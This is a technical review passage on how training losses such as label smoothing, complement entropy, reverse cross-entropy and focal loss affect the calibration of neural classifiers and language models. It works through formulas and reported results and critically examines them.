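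The benefit shrank in smaller LLaMA3 models, with three billion and one billion parameters. Huang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on output entropy. The logits come from multiplying the last hidden layer by a weight matrix, so the width of that layer, $D$, limits their size. For a vocabulary of size $V$, the lowest possible entropy scales roughly as $V e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}$, where $\rho$ depends on the size of the weights and activations. A narrow model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to concentrate probability enough to become overconfident, and smoothing can only reduce its confidence further.

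Gemma2-2B does not fit this account well. It is the smallest model in the main comparison and has a vocabulary of 256,000, yet it was the most overconfident on MMLU without smoothing and benefited the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's soft cap on the logits, but a cap shrinks large logits, which should make overconfidence less likely.

Label smoothing is also hard to combine with memory-efficient implementations of cross-entropy, which avoid storing the logits of all the wrong tokens, because smoothing needs the sum of those logits. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that accumulates this sum in small blocks. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, it used about 1.2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 28 gigabytes for a standard implementation.

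In a follow-up, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gain carries over to languages absent from the tuning data. They used translated versions of MMLU-style questions in up to 42 languages. In Yoruba, for example, instruction tuning raised confidence without improving accuracy, and label smoothing during tuning reduced the excess confidence. Averaged over languages, label smoothing lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model, tuning data and benchmark.

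The size of the gain varied widely. On GlobalMMLU, which has four answer options, smoothing reduced Gemma2-2B's calibration error from 31.7% to 4.4%, slightly below the 5.1% it had before instruction tuning. On MMLU-ProX, which has harder questions and up to ten options, smoothing reduced Llama-3.1-8B's error only from 15.9% to 15.3%, still above the 14.3% it had before tuning. Smoothing thus improved calibration in supervised tuning of open models with up to eight billion parameters, at least on multiple-choice questions. Neither study tested free-form answers or models trained further with reinforcement learning.

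## Losses that flatten only the wrong-class probabilities

Label smoothing caps the target probability and pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities. Complement objective training, guided complement entropy and reverse cross-entropy do the same to the wrong classes but let the target probability approach 1.

A loss can do this because the non-target entropy does not depend on the target logit. Let $r_k = p_k/(1-p_t)$ be the rescaled probability of wrong class $k$, and $H_t = -\sum_{k\neq t} r_k \log r_k$ the non-target entropy. In terms of logits, $r_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_{j\neq t} e^{z_j}$, so $z_t$ drops out, and the gradient is

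$$\frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_t} = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial H_t}{\partial z_k} = r_k(-\log r_k - H_t) \quad (k \neq t).$$

For output B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), this gradient is (0, −0.207, 0.104, 0.104). A step that increases the entropy lowers the logit of the strong rival and raises the other two. The target logit doesn't change, but a step of size 1 raises the target probability from 0.70 to 0.737, because the classes whose logits fall held most of the wrong-class probability. Any small step of this kind on the logits raises the target probability or leaves it unchanged. In a real network the logits share weights, so an update aimed at the wrong classes can also move the target logit.

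The entropy gradient also depends only on the proportions among the wrong classes, not on their total probability. If confidence rises to 0.999 while B's proportions stay the same, the cross-entropy gradient on the rival's logit shrinks to 0.0009, but the entropy gradient stays at −0.207.

### Complement objective training

In *Complement Objective Training*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) called the non-target entropy "complement entropy" and made it a second training objective. They conjectured that a network generalises better if no wrong class has a probability close to the target's.

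Each training step has two updates. The first lowers cross-entropy as usual, and the second raises the complement entropy, averaged over the batch. The extra pass through the network made training take about 1.6 times as long.

Chen and colleagues divided the complement entropy by $K-1$ to keep the learning rates of the original models. Its maximum is then $\log(K-1)/(K-1)$, which is 0.244 with ten classes and 0.007 with a thousand, so the second objective has much less influence when there are many classes.

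They compared test error, in percent, for five image networks:

| Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, complement training | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, complement training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 7.56 | 6.99 | 29.22 | 27.90 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.46 | 5.08 | 25.44 | 24.73 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 5.20 | 4.69 | 23.45 | 21.90 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 4.40 | 4.34 | 21.91 | 20.99 |
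| DenseNet-BC-121 | 4.72 | 4.67 | 21.73 | 20.54 |

The complement-training figures are means of five runs on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. The paper reports no spread for the CIFAR-10 baselines, and the two smallest gains on that dataset are only five or six more images classified correctly out of 10,000. The 12.5% relative improvement it claims for ResNeXt-29 is based on the best of the five runs. Using their mean instead gives 9.8%.

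The method reduced error on Tiny-ImageNet for all four networks tested, by 0.19 to 0.88 percentage points. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with it had 24.4% error, compared with a previously published 24.7% for cross-entropy. The method also reduced error on one-second speech commands from 6.06% to 4.50% and raised an English–Vietnamese translation model's BLEU score from 26.1 to 26.4.

Complement training consistently lowers error, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. *Learning with Hierarchical Complement Objective* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with the same lead author, reports errors of 27.93% for cross-entropy and 27.24% for complement training with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The gain is about half the earlier one, and the new cross-entropy baseline is almost as good as the earlier complement-trained network.

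### Guided complement entropy

Complement entropy cannot train a classifier by itself. An output that gives the target class a probability of 0.01 has the same complement entropy as one that gives it 0.99, if both split the remaining probability equally among the wrong classes. Optimizing complement entropy therefore doesn't lead the network to the right answer. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, describe this as a long flat valley in the loss. They also suspect that the gradients of the two alternating objectives compete.

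Their solution was a single loss that multiplies the complement entropy by a power of the target probability, the guiding factor:

$$L = -\,p_t^{\alpha}\,\frac{H_t}{\log(K-1)}$$

The paper prints the expression without the leading minus sign, so training would have to maximise it. With the minus sign, the loss ranges from 0 down to −1, approaching −1 only when the wrong-class probabilities are equal and the target probability approaches 1. The guiding factor lowers the loss as the target probability rises. It also weakens the pressure to equalise the wrong-class probabilities while the target probability is low.

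A smaller exponent $\alpha$, which is unrelated to the smoothing strength, makes the loss fall faster when the target probability is low and more slowly as it approaches 1. When the wrong classes are equally probable, raising the target probability from 0 to 0.1 gives 10% of the possible reduction in loss at $\alpha = 1$, 46% at $\alpha = 1/3$ and 63% at $\alpha = 1/5$.

With $\alpha = 1/3$, the loss is −0.888 for A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and −0.235 for B, although cross-entropy is the same for both. The loss can even be lower for a wrong prediction than for a correct one if the wrong-class probabilities are more equal. For example, it is −0.262 for the correct prediction (0.97, 0.028, 0.001, 0.001), but −0.271 for an output that gives the target only 0.02 and splits the rest equally among the other classes.

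Test error, in percent, depended heavily on the exponent:

| Loss | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 7.99 | 31.90 | 39.54 |
| Guided, α = 1/2 | 0.61 | 9.18 | 40.59 | 43.36 |
| Guided, α = 1/3 | 0.67 | 7.18 | 31.75 | 38.56 |
| Guided, α = 1/4 | 0.64 | 6.93 | 31.80 | 38.69 |
| Guided, α = 1/5 | 0.68 | 6.91 | 31.48 | 38.26 |

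At $\alpha = 1/2$ the guided loss was worse than cross-entropy on three of the four datasets, by almost nine points on CIFAR-100. The smaller exponents gave modest gains over baselines that were not especially strong. In the follow-up on hierarchies, the same type of network trained with cross-entropy reached 29.41% error on CIFAR-100, lower than any guided result. Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in resistance to adversarial examples, so they only needed accuracy not to suffer.

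### Reverse cross-entropy

Pang, Du and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples*, reached equal wrong classes by training the network to give the *lowest* probability to the right answer. The reverse label is 0 for the target and $1/(K-1)$ for every other class, and the loss is cross-entropy with that label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq t}\log s_k$$

Here $s$ is the softmax output during training. After training, one negates the logits $z_k$ before applying the softmax, which makes the least likely class the most likely. Since softmax probabilities are proportional to $e^{z_k}$, this is the same as replacing each $s_k$ with $1/s_k$ and rescaling so that they sum to one.

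The reverse label is the limit of ever stronger smoothing. Suppose one adds $\lambda$ times the reverse loss to ordinary cross-entropy. The sum is lowest when the target gets $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the wrong classes share the rest equally. For ten classes:

| λ | Target | Each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.111 |

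Ordinary label smoothing, with a strength between 0 and 1, reaches at most the third row, where the output is uniform. Beyond that point, the target is the least likely class. Pang and colleagues objected to moderate values of $\lambda$ because these values bias the output away from the one-hot label. At the limit, negating the logits recovers the one-hot label.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that every probability in the reverse output is within $\varepsilon$ of the reverse label, where $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/K$. After negation, every probability is within $\varepsilon(K-1)^2$ of the one-hot label, and any two wrong classes differ by at most $2\varepsilon^2(K-1)^2$. With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the output is within 0.081 of one-hot, and the wrong classes differ by at most 0.000162, whereas before negation they could differ by up to 0.002. Reducing $\varepsilon$ by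 a factor of ten reduces the first bound by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a hundred, so the wrong classes even out faster than the target approaches 1.

For example, if a ten-class reverse output gives the target 0.001 and each other class 0.111, the reciprocals are 1,000 and about 9, so the final confidence is 1,000/1,081 = 0.925. With a hundred classes, the same target value leaves about 0.0101 for each of the others, and the final confidence is only 0.093. The theorem's first bound is then 9.8, which doesn't constrain a probability because probabilities can't exceed 1. The training error would have to be about eight millionths to bring the bound back to 0.081.

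Reverse cross-entropy also changes how strongly training increases confidence. In the ten-class example, its gradient on the target logit is 0.001, while ordinary cross-entropy at the same final confidence has a gradient of magnitude 0.075. Both losses can always fall further as the logits grow, but reverse cross-entropy should raise confidence more slowly once an example is well classified.

Reverse cross-entropy had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 had a test error of 7.02% with reverse cross-entropy and 7.13% with cross-entropy, while ResNet-56 had 6.60% and 6.49%. Each difference is eleven images in 10,000, well within what chance would produce. On MNIST, the error was lower with reverse cross-entropy by 0.09 and 0.04 percentage points. Pang and colleagues used the same training settings for both losses, so switching requires no new tuning, at least on these two datasets.

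### When the wrong classes are not equally likely

Suppose the four classes are dog, cat, truck and ship, and the true probabilities for some blurry photographs are those of output B: 70% dog, 28% cat and 1% for each vehicle. The wrong-class probabilities are therefore unequal, and a strictly proper loss has its lowest average at B. The table shows each loss, averaged over the true probabilities, for three outputs with the same confidence. It approximates the alternating updates of complement training with a single loss, cross-entropy minus a third of the complement entropy.

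| Output | Cross-entropy | Complement training | Guided, α = 1/3 | Reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the true probabilities | 0.698 | 0.612 | −0.192 | 1.942 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.760 | 0.510 | −0.565 | 1.439 |
| A, equal wrong classes | 0.940 | 0.616 | −0.708 | 1.340 |

Of the four losses, only cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities. The guided and reverse losses are lowest at A, and complement training is lowest at the compromise between A and the true probabilities. These three losses are not strictly proper, and no amount of data would remove their bias.

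Under reverse cross-entropy, if the true probabilities are $q_k$, the average reverse label is $(1-q_k)/(K-1)$, so the optimal output after negation is proportional to $1/(1-q_k)$. For the blurry photographs this gives (0.494, 0.206, 0.150, 0.150). The classes keep their order, so the predicted class is still right, but the confidence is 21 percentage points too low. The shortfall grows with the number of classes. If the true probability of the top class is 99% and the others share the rest, the optimal confidence is 92% with ten classes and 50% with a hundred. Pang and colleagues call their procedure unbiased, which holds when each input has only one possible label. For ambiguous inputs, one could recover the true probabilities from the reverse output before negation, $s_k$, as $q_k = 1-(K-1)s_k$, provided the network had reached its optimum.

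How much this matters depends on how many inputs are ambiguous. A sharp photograph of a dog may resemble a cat more than a truck, but if such photographs always show dogs, the true probabilities of cat and truck are both zero. Resemblance makes one wrong class more probable than another only when what the network has learned is not enough to tell the classes apart.

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues measured ambiguity by collecting 511,400 human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image. They found that people divide their votes among particular classes for some images. A separate analysis of these labels, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), found that a label-uncertainty score averaged less than 0.1 over all the test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that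 classifiers got wrong. Equal wrong-class probabilities therefore describe most CIFAR-10 images reasonably well, but they fit poorly where classifiers make errors and users most need to know the likely alternatives.

Peterson and colleagues then trained eight types of network on either the human label distributions or one-hot labels for the same images. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, training on the human labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. It made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right. The networks also did about 5% better on a measure of whether their second guess was right. That measure is meaningless for an output that gives every wrong class the same probability. The human labels also soften the targets, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of knowing which wrong classes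 are plausible.

The group that invented complement training later raised the same objection. *Learning with Hierarchical Complement Objective* calls it "counter-intuitive" to flatten the probabilities of cat and truck together for a picture of a dog. Its alternative divides the wrong classes into those in the same category as the target and the rest, computes the entropy within each group, and adds the two. With animals and vehicles as the categories, output B already has the highest possible sum, because cat is alone in its group and the two vehicles are equal. The formula does not determine how much probability the animals should get relative to the vehicles, so that depends on cross-entropy and the network's generalisation.

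The hierarchical version had lower error than plain complement training for all seven networks tested on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes come in twenty groups of five. For ResNet-110, error was 27.93% with cross-entropy, 27.24% with plain complement training and 26.46% with the hierarchical version. On ImageNet with 52 groups, the errors were 24.7%, 24.4% and 24.0%. The advantage over the plain version disappeared when all classes formed one group or each class had its own, because the two methods are then the same. Some of the benefit of flattening therefore seems to depend on preserving the difference between similar and dissimilar classes. Label smoothing also removes this information from the penultimate features.

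### The missing calibration measurements

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether these losses improve calibration. The papers that introduced them report accuracy and adversarial experiments but not ECE, and recent comparisons leave them out. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares cross-entropy with six other training methods, including label smoothing, the margin penalty and focal loss, none of which flattens only the wrong-class probabilities. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists label smoothing, entropy regularisation and focal loss as the training methods for calibration.

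ECE would miss part of the effect anyway, because it uses only the top probability. A network that gives output A for each of the blurry photographs has an ECE of zero, yet it gives cat a probability of 0.10 when 28% of the photographs are cats. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2022) recommends static calibration error because it covers the classes the network did not predict. This measure compares the stated probability with the observed frequency for each class and averages the gaps. For these photographs the gaps are 0, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, so the error is 0.09.

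The mathematics gives some reason to doubt that flattening alone would fix overconfidence. For an unambiguous image, all three flattening losses, unlike label smoothing, keep falling as the target logit grows relative to the others, so confidence can keep rising after memorisation. Complement training may speed up this rise, since equalising the wrong-class logits tends to raise the target probability. Reverse cross-entropy is the most likely of the three to fix overconfidence, because it pushes confidence up less strongly and its optimal confidence on ambiguous inputs is low, but with many classes it could just as easily make the network underconfident.

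## Focal loss and its variants

The flattening losses still reward a network for raising a target probability that is already high. Focal loss cuts that reward. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for object detection, where easy background regions far outnumber the objects, so that training would concentrate on the hard cases. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the target probability rises:

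$$L = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

With an exponent $\gamma$ of zero this is cross-entropy. The gradient on each logit is $g(p_t)\,(p_k - y_k)$, the cross-entropy gradient times

$$g(p) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma p(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

For an exponent of 3:

| Target probability | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Gradient factor $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 1.679 | 1.289 |
| 0.3 | 1.204 | 0.413 | 0.874 |
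| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 0.385 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

When a classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.3, that example adds about as much to the cross-entropy loss as 11 examples at 0.9, and about as much to the focal loss with γ = 3 as 3,900 of them.

### The entropy bound

Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed the loss as a remedy for overconfidence. One of their arguments connects it to the confidence penalty. For a general label distribution $q$, focal loss is $-\sum_k q_k(1-p_k)^\gamma\log p_k$. Bernoulli's inequality gives $(1-p_k)^\gamma \ge 1-\gamma p_k$ when $\gamma \ge 1$, and $-\log p_k$ is never negative, so

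$$L \;\ge\; -\sum_k q_k\log p_k + \gamma\sum_k q_k\,p_k\log p_k.$$

Every $q_k$ is at most 1 and every $p_k\log p_k$ is at most 0, so the last sum is no smaller than $\sum_k p_k\log p_k = -H(p)$. The first sum is $\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q)$, and $H(q)$ is never negative. Hence

$$L \;\ge\; \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \gamma H(p).$$

The right-hand side is the confidence penalty with weight $\gamma$. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that minimizing focal loss fits the model to the labels and raises the entropy of its output.

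This argument is weaker than it looks because the bound is loose. Consider the predictions A = (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and B = (0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01), where the first entry is the target's probability. With one-hot labels and an exponent of 3, focal loss is 0.0096 for both, while the bound is −2.46 for A and −1.74 for B because A has higher entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that with one-hot labels only the target's own entropy term, $-p_t\log p_t$, matters. They also note that focal loss is still lowest when the output equals the one-hot label, so unlike the confidence penalty it has no optimum at finite logits.

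### How focal loss slows the growth of the weights

Their other argument, which explains more, is about the gradient. Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by a factor $g$. With $\gamma = 1$, $g$ is above 1 when the target probability is below $1/e$ (about 0.37) and below 1 when it is higher. Focal loss therefore produces larger gradients than cross-entropy early in training and smaller ones once the network is fairly sure of an example.

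When $1-p_t$ is a small number $\varepsilon$, the gradient on the target logit has magnitude of about $\varepsilon$ under cross-entropy and $(\gamma+1)\varepsilon^{\gamma+1}$ under focal loss. If gradient descent acted directly on the gap between the target logit and the others, the gap would grow like $\log s$ over $s$ steps under cross-entropy and like $\log s/(\gamma+1)$ under focal loss. With $\gamma = 3$, it would grow a quarter as fast, but still without bound.

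Mukhoti and colleagues compared focal loss with cross-entropy by training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs. The last layer's weights were larger with focal loss at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, as the cross-entropy network began to overfit. They repeated the comparison on a two-class linear model with 10% of its labels flipped and no weight decay. Both losses produced the same decision regions, but the model trained with cross-entropy had much larger weights and nearly always assigned more than 90% confidence to its errors.

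Stopping cross-entropy training at the epoch with the lowest validation ECE improved calibration but gave a much higher test error, so early stopping was not a good substitute for focal loss.

### The sample-dependent exponent and the results of 2020

A larger exponent restrains the weights more, but it can also stall training. At $\gamma = 7$, the gradient factor $g$ is only 0.05 at a target probability of 0.5, well before the network is confident. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore varied the exponent by example. They wanted $g$ to be above 1 for examples with a target probability below about 0.25 and below 1 for the rest, and derived a formula for the exponent at which $g$ crosses 1 at a chosen probability. Their final schedule, FLSD-53, uses an exponent of 5 when the target probability is below 0.2 and 3 otherwise. The switch makes little difference to the gradient. At a target probability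 of 0.1, $g$ is 1.35 with an exponent of 5 and 1.29 with an exponent of 3.

The table shows ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, for seven of their eleven combinations of dataset and network:

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Focal, γ = 3 | FLSD-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.35 → 1.35 | 1.48 → 1.42 | 1.55 → 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.41 → 1.09 | 1.55 → 1.02 | 1.87 → 1.07 |
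| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 17.52 → 3.42 | 5.13 → 1.97 | 4.50 → 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 19.05 → 4.43 | 8.64 → 3.95 | 8.56 → 4.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 15.32 → 5.48 | 1.87 → 1.87 | 1.76 → 1.76 |
| 20 Newsgroups, convolutional network | 17.92 → 2.39 | 8.67 → 3.51 | 6.92 → 2.19 |
| SST film reviews, Tree-LSTM | 7.37 → 2.62 | 16.05 → 1.78 | 9.19 → 1.83 |

These results made focal loss a standard baseline for calibration. Before scaling, FLSD-53 beat cross-entropy in ten of the eleven cases, often by a wide margin. After scaling, it was ahead in all eleven, but by no more than 0.4 points on CIFAR-10. Test error was mostly similar, though it rose from 26.7% to 28.0% on 20 Newsgroups.

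The exception is the film reviews, where focal loss with an exponent of 3 more than doubled the calibration error. That task has only two classes, and focal loss is biased towards low confidence in two-class problems.

### Why the best report is too cautious

Suppose inputs of a certain kind belong to the first of two classes 90% of the time, and the exponent is 1. If the network reports $p$ for that class, its average loss is

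$$-0.9\,(1-p)\log p \;-\; 0.1\,p\log(1-p).$$

Suppose the more common of two classes has a true probability of 0.90. With an exponent of 1, predicting 0.90 for that class gives an expected focal loss of 0.217, while predicting 0.77 gives the minimum, 0.167. At a prediction of 0.90, focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by only 0.1 when the common class occurs, but by 0.9 when the rare class occurs. The network can therefore lower its expected loss by giving the rare class more than its true probability. The prediction that minimizes the loss falls to 0.69 with an exponent of 2 and 0.65 with an exponent of 3.

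Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that focal loss is not strictly proper for any exponent above zero. They also proved that the damage is limited. At the best report, a small increase in any class's probability must bring the same reduction in average loss, or the network could gain by moving probability from one class to another. For class $k$, with true probability $q_k$, that reduction is $q_k\,g(p_k)/p_k$, where $g$ is the gradient factor from before. Setting it equal across classes gives

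$$q_k = \frac{p_k/g(p_k)}{\sum_j p_j/g(p_j)}.$$

This formula recovers the true probabilities from the best report without fitting any parameters. For a report of 0.774 and an exponent of 1, it returns 0.90. Since $p/g(p)$ increases with $p$, the classes keep their order, so the predicted class is still the most likely one.

The bias is nearly always towards underconfidence. Whatever the exponent, the confidence that minimizes the expected loss is too low whenever it is above 0.5 and below 1. With two classes, it is always too low unless one class is certain or both are equally likely. With many classes, it can be too high when no class is likely. For example, suppose there are a thousand classes and the exponent is 1. If one class has a true probability of 9% and the others are equally likely, the loss-minimizing confidence for that class is 10%.

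Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that, on real networks, the formula greatly improved ECE on SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers, but worsened it on CIFAR-10. The formula assumes that the network has reached the loss's optimum under the true probabilities. A large network that has memorised one-hot labels is overconfident instead, and this becomes apparent when the formula reverses the focal loss's reduction in confidence.

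The exponents that gave the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 support that explanation. The best value was 0 for an 8-layer ResNet, 1 for 20 layers and 2 for 110 layers, and it rose to 3 when the 110-layer network was trained on a tenth of the data. As with label smoothing, networks that overfit more needed more bias to offset it. In additional tests, focal loss was less desirable than cross-entropy on most of 30 datasets.

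### Focal loss as a built-in temperature

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) reinterprets the recovery formula as part of the loss. Focal loss on the network's output equals a proper loss on that output after the recovery formula has sharpened it. Training therefore fits the sharpened probabilities to the labels, but at test time the output is used without sharpening. This lowers confidence, which offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting.

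With two classes, the sharpening is almost the same as temperature scaling. Komisarenko and Kull proved that it lies between scaling with $1/T = \gamma+1$ and with $1/T = \gamma+1-\tfrac12\log(\gamma+1)$, and found a close fit at

$$\frac{1}{T} \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85.$$

For an exponent of 1, this gives $1/T = 1.8$, which turns 0.774 into 0.902. With three classes, the match is less close, and the error reaches 8 percentage points at high exponents.

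They estimate that common exponents are equivalent to a temperature of 0.4 to 0.5 during training, while networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of 2 to 2.5 after training. The product of the two is about 1, so the focal-trained network needs little correction. The same calculation explains the film-review result in Mukhoti and colleagues' table. An exponent of 3 with two classes corresponds to a temperature of 0.27, and the cross-entropy network needed 1.8. The product is 0.49, close to the focal network's fitted temperature of 0.5.

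Komisarenko and Kull's own ResNet-50 networks went from overconfident to underconfident as the exponent rose. These are the temperatures that minimised ECE on validation data:

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.40 |
| Focal, γ = 1 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Focal, γ = 3 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Focal, γ = 7 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

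A focal loss exponent of 3 was almost exactly right for Tiny-ImageNet but too strong for CIFAR-10. With an exponent of 7, training did not collapse, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. Choosing an exponent is therefore much like choosing a temperature before training, without knowing how much the network will overfit.

### Severe miscalibration in an intensive-care model

Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, used focal loss to train a network on 74,822 intensive-care stays. The network predicted, hour by hour, whether a patient would die, start drugs to raise blood pressure or go on a ventilator within 24 hours. Only 2.8% of the hourly samples were positive. The loss had an exponent of 2, gave positive samples three times as much weight as negative ones, and included label smoothing of 0.05.

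The model ranked patients fairly well, with an AUROC of 79%, but its ECE was 0.2129. Scaling with a temperature of 0.26 reduced the ECE to 0.0240. Sadanandan fitted that temperature on the test set and describes the result as a proof of concept. Overfitting is unlikely to have improved the result much, since the fit used one parameter and over 800,000 samples, but the experiment doesn't show whether the same temperature would work at another hospital.

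The study does not separate the effects of the three ingredients. The recovery formula gives a rough idea. For an hour with a true risk of 2.8%, the best report under focal loss alone is 21%, and tripling the weight of positives raises it to 29%. Focal loss could therefore account for most of the error by itself. (The network is underconfident in the usual outcome, no deterioration, so it overstates the risk.)

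The probabilities were still poor after temperature scaling. Their ECE of 0.024 was nearly as large as the event rate of 2.8%. The mean squared error of the predicted risk fell from 0.0760 to 0.0303, but predicting 2.8% for every patient would have given a lower error of 0.027. Temperature scaling cannot undo the extra weight on positives because that weight shifts the logits in one direction, while temperature scaling only divides them by a constant.

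### Dual focal loss: less underconfidence

Tao, Dong and Xu (2023) set out to reduce the underconfidence without losing the restraint. They objected that focal loss, like cross-entropy, takes no account of the target's rivals. Dual focal loss adds a term for one of them:

$$L = -(1 - p_t + p_j)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

Here $p_j$ is the largest probability below the target's. When the prediction is right, this is the probability of the most probable wrong class. With an exponent of 3, the loss is 0.023 for A and 0.070 for B, so this variant does distinguish them. When the prediction is wrong, however, the definition of $p_j$ excludes the classes ranked above the target. For the output (0.30, 0.60, 0.08, 0.02), with the first class as target, $p_j$ is 0.08, not 0.60.

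Tao and colleagues prove that their loss preserves the order of the classes, and argue that it produces underconfident predictions over a smaller range than focal loss does. The two-class example is consistent with this. With a true probability of 0.90 and an exponent of 1, the expected loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.83 (taking $p_j$ as zero when no class ranks below the target), which is still too low but closer than the 0.77 under focal loss.

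### Inverse focal loss: overconfidence that can be corrected later

Wang, Feng and Zhang, in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, questioned whether a network needs to be calibrated when training ends. Overconfidence at that point does no harm if engineers are going to rescale confidence afterwards. But the network's confidence must still separate easy inputs from hard ones, because a single temperature cannot restore a distinction that training has erased. Wang and colleagues argue that label smoothing, penalties on the logits and focal loss all erase some of this distinction by bringing average confidence down to average accuracy without calibrating individual cases.

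In one set of experiments, focal loss reduced the ECE of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100 from 19.53% to 2.34%. But after temperature scaling, the cross-entropy network had the lower ECE, at 1.35% compared with 2.14%. Cross-entropy also outperformed focal loss after scaling on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and 20 Newsgroups.

The comparison put focal loss at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues chose each exponent for the lowest ECE *before* scaling, measured on the test data. This favoured large exponents, which reduced accuracy. On 20 Newsgroups, accuracy was 59% with focal loss and 73% with cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues used milder settings and other networks, and found that focal loss did better after scaling. The argument also depends on having labelled data that resemble the inputs the system will receive.

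Wang and colleagues went on to reverse the focal weighting, so that confident examples count for more:

$$L = -(1+p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

The inverse focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by (1 + p)^γ, where p is the probability the network gives the target class. With γ = 3, the gradient with respect to p is 5.8 times that of cross-entropy at p = 0.9 and 0.37 times at p = 0.3. The loss is meant to make networks more overconfident, and it does. After their outputs were rescaled, these networks were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy in some cases but not all.

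### AdaFocal: an exponent that follows validation calibration

All these losses fix their exponents in advance. Ghosh, Schaaf and Gormley (2022), in *AdaFocal*, showed that no single value suits every level of confidence. They sorted a CIFAR-10 network's validation predictions into 15 equal groups by confidence. An exponent of 4 gave the lowest ECE overall. In the least confident group, exponents of 4 and 5 calibrated the network well, and 3 left it overconfident. But in the middle group, 3 was about right, and 4 and 5 made the network underconfident.

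AdaFocal keeps a separate exponent for each group $b$ and updates it during training:

$$\gamma_b \leftarrow \gamma_b\,\exp\bigl(\lambda(C_b - A_b)\bigr)$$

$C_b$ is the group's mean confidence on validation data, $A_b$ is its accuracy, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the exponent changes. Each training example uses the exponent of the group that its target probability falls into. If a group has a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, then with $\lambda = 1$ the next update raises its exponent by about 10%, and the exponent keeps rising until the gap closes. An earlier version set the exponent directly to $\exp(\lambda(C_b - A_b))$, so it returned to 1 as soon as the group was calibrated, which undid the increase that had calibrated it. If a group is underconfident, its exponent shrinks, and once it falls below a set threshold, AdaFocal switches that group to inverse focal loss.

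The method relies on training and validation confidence moving together, which Ghosh and colleagues observed in the networks they examined. They report substantially better calibration than with a fixed exponent, and better detection of unfamiliar inputs.

Komisarenko and Kull could not reproduce AdaFocal's calibration results, even after corresponding with the AdaFocal team, and suspect that small differences in settings such as weight decay were the cause. In their runs, after temperature scaling, AdaFocal had a higher ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (1.80% versus 1.03%), about the same on CIFAR-100 (2.96% versus 3.01%), and a clearly lower one on Tiny-ImageNet (2.97% versus 5.57%).

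## Adding calibration error itself to the loss

AdaFocal measures calibration on validation data and adjusts the loss in response. A more direct approach makes calibration error a term in the loss:

$$L = -\log p_t + \lambda \times \text{calibration penalty}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. ECE is the obvious choice of penalty, but gradient descent handles it badly.
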